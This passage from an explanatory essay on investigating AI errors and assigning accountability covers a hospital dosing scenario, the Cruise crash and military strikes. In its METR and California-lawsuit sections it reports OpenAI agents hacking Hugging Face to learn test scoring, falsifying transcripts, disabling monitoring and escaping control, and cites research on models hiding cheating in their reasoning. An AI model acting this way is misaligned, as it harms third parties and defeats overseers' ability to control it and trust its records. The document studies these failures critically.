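This is strong evidence that the old entry caused the assistant's proposal. If the reruns reproduce the conditions of the incident, at least about 98 percent of the errors made with the old list would not have happened with the correct one. Chance alone could put this figure anywhere from roughly 94 to 99 percent, mostly because three errors are too few to measure a rate precisely.

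The calculation assumes that the model, its instructions, its settings and its tools are the same as on the day of the error. It also assumes that the runs don't influence one another, which they might if the assistant keeps a memory of earlier cases. Finally, it assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the dose in the list entry. If the person correcting the dose also gave the entry today's date, the test can't separate the effect of the dose from the effect of the date.

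The result also doesn't mean that the list deserves 98 percent of the blame. Investigators could run a second test in which hurried clinicians see the same proposal on the same screen. Suppose 24 out of 40 approve it, compared with six out of 40 who have plenty of time. By the same formula, removing the hurry would prevent 75 percent of the approvals. The two figures add up to 173 percent because the accident needed both failures, so preventing either would have stopped it.

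The reruns of the assistant don't show why this clinician approved the dose. Possible reasons include the workload, a screen that hid the date, or months in which the assistant had always been right. Interviews and the approval log would help investigators find out. If clinicians on that ward normally approve proposals within four seconds, the problem extends beyond this clinician's decision.

The reruns also don't explain why the list was wrong. Investigators would have to trace the specialist's letter and find out who was supposed to enter the change. They could also check a random sample of lists. If 24 out of 300 are out of date, the hospital has a problem that would remain even if it went back to paper prescriptions.

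Finally, testing one change at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. OpenAI thought GPT-4o's flattery probably came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. For the hospital, that could mean testing a new search tool and new instructions together as well as separately.

### Finding the missing check and testing the remedy

The tree and the tests should show where somebody could easily have stopped the error. In this case, a program could compare each proposed dose with the last one the pharmacy dispensed and hold any tenfold increase until a clinician gives a reason. The program and the assistant would use different records, so an old list wouldn't cause both to fail. Reminding clinicians to be careful would be much weaker, for the reasons given in the study of Australian hospitals.

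Investigators then need to test the remedy beyond the original case, on other drugs, other kinds of outdated entry and some patients who really do need a much higher dose. If the new check catches 195 of 200 dangerous orders but also holds 3,000 correct ones a month, clinicians will soon learn to dismiss it without reading it. Someone should review how often they override it, and why, after three months. If the hospital closes the case on the day it installs the check, it won't know whether the check worked.

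### Cruise: a good reconstruction and an incomplete account

Two reviews of a robotaxi crash show how well investigators can reconstruct an AI error, and what they can leave out. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driverless car ran over her, stopped briefly, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived. Cruise (2024) published a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

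Exponent inspected the car, met Cruise's engineers and went through the recorded sensor data frame by frame. It timed the important events to a hundredth of a second, relative to the moment the car hit the pedestrian. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the car would have had to brake by then to avoid her. It began braking 0.25 seconds before it hit her. Exponent thought an ordinary driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards.

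The car drove on because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. Just before contact, the sensors used to locate the impact detected only the woman's raised leg. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over after this kind of side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop. If Exponent is right, correcting either the misclassification or the map error might have kept the car where it was.

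Exponent also ruled out a plausible cause of the dragging, which was that the software had repeatedly stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian as she fell. After a collision, the software responds in the same way to every object that isn't a vehicle, so a steady and correct label would have made no difference, and fixing only the labelling would have left the danger in place.

Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video for several regulators but didn't mention the dragging, planning to let the video "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from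 seeing the whole video clearly.

Cruise's written report that day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, omitted the most important fact, the dragging, and so did the report it filed ten days after the crash. According to NHTSA's later consent order with Cruise, the company had handed over the complete video before it submitted the first report. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching that video, and would have missed the dragging if it had relied on the company's summary. Cruise agreed to pay a penalty of $1.5 million.

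Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The settlement included a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for commissioning a thorough review and publishing it. Still, it is odd that the public has to depend on a law firm's view of its own client's intentions.

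Some evidence was lost even with Cruise's full cooperation. The company's database could show which employees had opened the crash file, but not whether they had looked at the photographs. Contractors who monitored the cars remotely had seen some of the events live, but Cruise didn't interview them until more than a week later. One reportedly described seeing and hearing "the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned about two of these contractors only after mass lay-offs in December. One of the two declined an interview and the other never replied. According to Fortune (2024), the inquiry couldn't establish exactly what the remote team saw.

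Separating the engineering questions from the legal ones had advantages, as it does in the Air Force's two boards. But Exponent treated Cruise's safety culture and overall safety systems as outside its task, and Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to technical experts. Neither firm explained why nobody had caught the wrong map label, or whether Cruise had planned for a person trapped under a car. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, although GM was also the firm's client.

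### METR's review of OpenAI's agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to examine some of the raw evidence. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings from its own inquiry.

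Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed a list of seven questions with them. The list excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The three investigators spent six days at the company instead of the two initially planned. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that the text indicates any removals important to their conclusions.

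They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, so they checked whether they had been given enough by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A military could test its strike log in the same way, by taking a random sample of strikes that it knows about from other records and looking for each one in the log.

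The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy because agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of them. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out more convincing forgeries. The data tapes from the Vincennes could settle an argument because nobody on the ship had altered them. Investigators of AI agents need logs that the agents cannot change.

The material was also far too long for three people to read. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5 percent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a sensible check.

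Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by finding out how the test was scored, rather than by stealing the answers. OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The revised explanation has good support. Many agents discussed the scoring in their reasoning, and many had tasks with no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. Activity also dropped after they found nothing helpful about the scoring. The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, for reasons the investigators didn't know.

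Reruns could have tested the explanation more directly by showing whether similar agents still attacked when given only solvable tasks, or when told exactly how the scoring worked. But about 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. That may have been prudent, but it removed the best means of finding out what had caused the behaviour. The remaining evidence is too weak to support a claim much stronger than "seemed".

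Commenters on the LessWrong forum were divided over *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that a report OpenAI could edit wasn't independent in any sense, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB gets. Others thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account, and one pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the data proved insufficient. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. Investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't depend on such invitations.

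### Withdrawn models, random outputs and unreliable explanations

A model can also become unavailable because developers routinely replace models every few months. The name on the hospital's screen may stay the same when the model changes. If the new version makes the dosing error in only ten of 200 runs, investigators can use that result to estimate the risk to current patients, but they learn little about the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers give investigators secure access to the old version, with its settings and the surrounding code. Even then, a website or database that the agent consulted may have changed. Investigators can instead use saved copies of what each tool returned, as long as the agent doesn't request anything new during the rerun.

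Because an AI assistant's output is partly random, investigators can easily misread a failure to reproduce an error. Suppose the assistant makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 runs. Investigators who run it 200 times have about an 82 percent chance of never seeing the mistake, and they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A company that tries a complaint ten times and reports that it "could not reproduce the problem" has hardly tested it. If the assistant is used a million times a month, the mistake would still occur about 1,000 times a month.

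If someone asks the assistant the next day why it proposed the dose, it produces new text that may have no connection with how it arrived at that dose. Reasoning that it wrote before proposing the dose is better evidence, since it may show that the assistant had the old list and calculated from the figure there. That reasoning can still be misleading. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions so that the right answer was always the first option. Models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for their choice.

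Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. The paper also cites Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. Investigators therefore need to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how far to trust its written reasoning.

Investigators can use the assistant's written reasoning to choose which tests to run. Suppose the assistant wrote that it had taken the specialist's letter into account. If removing the letter from its input makes no difference to its output over several hundred runs, the investigators should trust that result over the assistant's statement.

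## Who answers for the harm, and what do victims receive?

Investigators may establish exactly why the hospital patient received ten times the correct dose, but she may get no apology and no money for her care. "Accountability" can mean acknowledging harm, explaining it, making amends to the victims or punishing whoever was at fault. An organisation can do some of these without the others, as the US military did after its strikes in Kunduz and Kabul.

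### Kunduz and Kabul

President Obama apologised to MSF within days of the hospital strike, and almost seven months later CENTCOM published a censored version of the investigators' report. The investigators had identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might call for discipline. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016), one officer lost his command, six people were sent to counselling, seven received letters of reprimand and two had to retrain. None faced criminal charges. Because officials removed the names, outsiders can't tell whether commanders punished the people who planned the operation more severely than the gunship's crew.

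Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2016) called these punishments out of proportion to the deaths of 42 people. It also objected that victims could neither sue the US military nor claim compensation. Victims did receive payments of $3,000 for each person wounded and $6,000 for each person killed, according to Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*. A 25-year-old nurse who had lost an eye and an arm called his payment "insulting", according to NPR's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined in Mistaken Airstrikes on Afghan Hospital* (2016). The military paid more than 170 individuals and families. If 42 of those payments were for deaths and the rest for injuries, they came to about $640,000. The Pentagon approved $5.7 million, about nine times as much, to rebuild the hospital.

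The military took almost three weeks to admit that the Kabul strike was a mistake, and it punished nobody. Its spokesman blamed a breakdown in process and said the strike was "not the result of negligence", misconduct or poor leadership, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) recounts that the Air Force inspector general had blamed no individual but had pointed out that commanders could still retrain or fire people. Two top commanders advised against further action, and Defense Secretary Austin agreed, according to Babb (2021), in *US Military Will Not Punish Personnel Over Deadly Errant Strike in Kabul*. One of those commanders was the head of Central Command, whose headquarters was responsible for the strike.

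The Pentagon also offered the victims' relatives money and help moving to the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. pledges to pay relatives of Afghan civilians killed in drone strike* (October 2021). The move took more than a year. The money still hadn't arrived in May 2023, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023). When Drop Site News later interviewed the family in the United States, they still hadn't been paid and were on food stamps. Their lawyers described their talks with the government as constructive, but the talks were confidential, so it is hard to know what delayed the payment.

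Cruise, the robotaxi company, makes a useful comparison.

| | Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Kabul drone strike, 2021 | Cruise crash, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging | The president apologised within days | The military admitted its mistake after almost three weeks | Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports |
| Explaining | A long, censored report | A briefing and a short summary | Two detailed reviews |
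| Repairing | $3,000 or $6,000 per victim, and money for the building | Relocation, and a promised payment that hadn't arrived years later | A settlement with the pedestrian, reportedly $8–12 million |
| Punishing | Administrative measures against 16 people | Nobody | Fines for the company, and nine executives dismissed |

The pedestrian in the Cruise case survived and received perhaps a thousand times as much as a bereaved family in Kunduz. She received more because she could sue, unlike the families in Kunduz, rather than because Cruise's conduct was a thousand times worse.

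### What a condolence payment is

Condolence payments are *ex gratia*, meaning the payer gives the money out of goodwill. They aren't compensation or an admission of fault, and nobody has a legal right to one. Commanders can therefore pay quickly after a lawful strike, without waiting for anyone to decide who was to blame. But they can also decline to pay, or offer an amount unrelated to the family's loss.

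Payments are rare even though money is available. In its defence act for 2020, Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on them. The Pentagon paid nothing that year, although it accepted that its operations had killed about 23 civilians. Some families may be impossible to find or unsafe to visit, and in some places a payment could end up with an armed group. These problems could explain why some of the money went unspent, but they are unlikely to explain why all of it did.

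Victims receive more when a government presses their case. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The United States settled in 1996 and agreed to pay $300,000 for each wage-earning Iranian victim and $150,000 for each of the others. These payments were also *ex gratia*, so *ex gratia* payments don't have to be token amounts.

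### Why a fatal mistake may leave nobody guilty

CENTCOM said that the Kunduz strike was not a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". A Human Rights Watch director called this "flatly wrong" (Common Dreams, 2016). The dispute is partly over whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a high and unjustifiable risk, is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a person can commit a war crime intentionally or recklessly, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, explains that the US military generally reads "willfully" as "deliberately". American military law also has no separate war-crime offences, so a prosecutor would have to use ordinary ones such as murder or manslaughter, which one former military lawyer considers a poor fit.

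The statute of the International Criminal Court is narrower still. It requires intent and knowledge, so even an unreasonable mistake leads to acquittal, according to the law professor Adil Haque, whose work Talbert and Wolfendale discuss in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*. A soldier who never considered whether civilians were present would have a better defence than one who considered it and fired anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether the mistake should have to be reasonable as well as honest. The United States and Iran haven't joined the court in any case.

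Carelessness below the level of recklessness is usually called negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. When many people are negligent, the law can fail to reach any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong target has to get past five people. Each catches the error 60 percent of the time if careful and 40 percent if careless. If all five are careful, the error gets through about 1 percent of the time. If all five are careless, it gets through almost 8 percent of the time:

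0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010 and 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

Their combined carelessness made the deaths more than seven times as likely. But if just one of them had been careful, the risk would still have been about 5 percent. A prosecutor could show only that each person raised the risk by half, and none of them knew that the building was a school.

Haque proposes a war crime of negligent killing, which would cover people who should have known that their targets were protected. Many countries already prosecute motorists who kill through carelessness, so the idea has precedent. A soldier under fire has far less time and information than a motorist, but a court could allow for that when deciding what was reasonable. The harder problem is that the crime would still require a guilty individual, so it would suit a commander who ignored a clear warning better than five people who each did a slightly poor job.

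### Can such deaths be "honest mistakes"?

The Pentagon called the Kabul strike an honest mistake. The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale think few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes deserve that description. In their view, people deserve blame when their actions show too little concern for others, and failing to notice a danger can show this. Not knowing who was in a building doesn't excuse someone who would have checked more carefully if their own children might have been inside.

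Talbert and Wolfendale draw on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic collateral damage", deaths that recur predictably because of the weapons, rules and procedures a military chooses. Crawford points out that civilian deaths rose and fell as American rules changed, so they can't all have been unavoidable. To judge how much care is enough, Talbert and Wolfendale propose that planners should take at least as much care with foreign civilians as they would consider appropriate if an enemy's operations were endangering American civilians.

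The philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy argue that training, military culture and combat can damage people's moral judgement so badly that they aren't responsible even for atrocities. Talbert and Wolfendale reply that responsibility depends on how the victim could reasonably interpret the act. In their view, a torturer who sincerely believes that torture is permissible still treats his prisoner with contempt, and the prisoner can rightly blame him.

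That reply works better for torture than for a mistaken strike. A prisoner can see how the torturer treats him, but a family in Kunduz couldn't hear the crew repeatedly asking whether they had the right building. The crew showed some concern by asking, but not enough to check the no-strike list. The criticism of the institution is stronger. Once reviewers have told a military several times that its crews lack information about hospitals and aid offices, the next mistaken strike on one is hard to call an honest mistake, even if everyone on duty was honest.

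### Paying without proving fault

If the main fault lies in an institution, victims might do better under a system that doesn't depend on finding an individual guilty. Crootof, the law professor who blames the Pentagon for preventable targeting mistakes, has proposed one called "war torts". (A tort is a wrong for which a civil court can order someone to pay.) States would have to pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not their attacks were lawful. Prosecutors could still bring war-crimes cases against individuals.

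States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the launch was careful. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada C$3 million. New Zealand similarly uses a public fund to cover people injured by medical treatment. They don't have to prove that a doctor was careless, and in return they generally can't sue for damages.

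The obvious objection to such a treaty is that powerful states won't sign it, since they drop most of the bombs. False claims are also a difficulty, though assessors already have to decide which reports to believe. Some would worry that enemies might place civilians near targets to make attacks expensive. A rich country might also treat the payment as a fee for killing people, but that objection seems weak when countries often pay nothing now.

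Compensating victims would probably be affordable. The Pentagon has accepted that it killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in Yemen in 2025. If it paid a hypothetical $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each injury, the total would be about $27 million. That is nine times the annual limit for condolence payments, but the Yemen campaign reportedly cost more than $1 billion in its first month.

### Who is responsible when a machine was involved?

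In the hospital case, the developer can say its assistant only drafts prescriptions. The hospital can say its clinicians must review every draft. The clinician can say the hospital told her to use the tool and gave her 11 patients to see. After Minab, Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data, and Anthropic's chief executive said a human makes the final decision. These statements may all be true.

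In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow later made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

This claim is too strong for most of the cases so far. A company that cannot predict a particular error may still know that errors of that kind will occur, and it can choose whether to release the system, what to test and who will check the output. The managers who dropped the hospital's second signature made an ordinary decision with a foreseeable risk. An apparent gap in responsibility often means that several people each had a share of it and nobody recorded who had agreed to do what. There may be a real gap in punishment, because none of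 those shares amounts to a crime, but a court or a fund could still make somebody pay.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even though that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who absorbs the blame protects the technology and the company that made it.

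In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software hadn't been designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits Elish's description well, since Vasquez received nearly all of the punishment. But she did deserve some of the blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

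By contrast, after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case against all of them because the deaths arose from combat. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI contractors, civilians harmed by AI-assisted targeting will have no more success suing the developer than suing the army.

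### The law in December 2026

In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the victim because someone else contributed to the harm. If the hospital's assistant was defective, the developer would have to pay the patient in full, and could then try to recover part of that from the hospital.

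Under the directive, a court can also order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has if the patient presents a plausible case. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient can show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court can then presume it.

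Her case would still not be easy. The developer would argue that the assistant worked properly and the medication list was wrong. The court would then have to decide whether people are entitled to expect such a tool to notice a conflicting letter. If the hospital bought the assistant before the new rules, the 1985 directive applies, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

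The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it offers almost nothing to the family that lost its benefits. A companion proposal would have made it easier to sue over those excluded harms when someone was at fault, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025, so the family would have to rely on national law.

The EU's AI Act fines companies, but the money goes to public budgets rather than to victims. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for practices the Act bans outright. For most other violations, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act doesn't apply to purely military uses, so it wouldn't have covered Minab even if EU law applied in Iran.

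American states are suing under much older laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and missed signs for several weeks that agents had escaped. This directly answers the idea of a responsibility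 gap, since the state doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI predicted this particular attack. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators the details.

OpenAI answers that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It says it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Pointing to other labs is a weak defence, because a whole industry can be careless. The steps OpenAI says it has taken are more relevant, particularly to what a judge should order the company to change.

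*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each loss of control counts as a violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, too little to matter much to OpenAI. If each Californian whom the company misled about safety counts as a violation, a million such users would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. The state also wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and repayment of money that people lost because of those practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the state wants the company to give up profits from the alleged conduct.

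### When should people who report errors be protected?

Boone notes that the complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report that agents had disabled monitoring. Lawyers at another company might conclude that their company should publish less. But because the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding most of its incidents, they might equally conclude that the danger lies in disclosing only some of them.

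Aviation deals with this by separating safety inquiries from blame, and protecting people who report seems to increase reporting. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but controllers have to report the problems they know about before anyone else can fix them.

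A calculation with invented numbers shows why people stay silent. Suppose an engineer who reports a mistake can expect a penalty of 30 units. If she hides it, there is a 5 percent chance that someone will find out, and the penalty will then be 100. The expected penalty for hiding it is only 5, so she has a strong reason to say nothing. Her employer could change that by reducing the penalty for reporting to 2 or raising the penalty for concealment above 600. Raising the penalty for concealment alone would be harsh and would work only if she believed the threat. A moderate version of both makes more sense, with leniency for people who report promptly and serious consequences for people who conceal or lie.

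Cruise's omission of the dragging from a report to the federal regulator is the clearest case of conduct that no such scheme should protect. A promise of leniency for mistakes would have been reasonable for the engineers whose software misread the collision, but not for whoever decided on that omission. Safety specialists often ask whether another competent person, with the same training and information, might have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent the next accident.

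Protecting a company is also different from protecting its staff. An engineer seldom profits much from a dangerous release, but the company may. If companies could escape liability by reporting harm, they could take risks and keep the profits even when someone got hurt. It would be better to protect engineers from discipline and prosecution for honest mistakes, but still make the company pay the victim. Confidentiality should cover what engineers tell investigators, but not the logs, which the victim may need in court. Paying victims without proof of fault would also help, because they would no longer need an engineer's confession to get compensation.

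Punishing people doesn't always prevent the military from publishing what happened. It disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz strike and published hundreds of pages about what they did, whereas it disciplined nobody over the Kabul strike and kept the full report secret.
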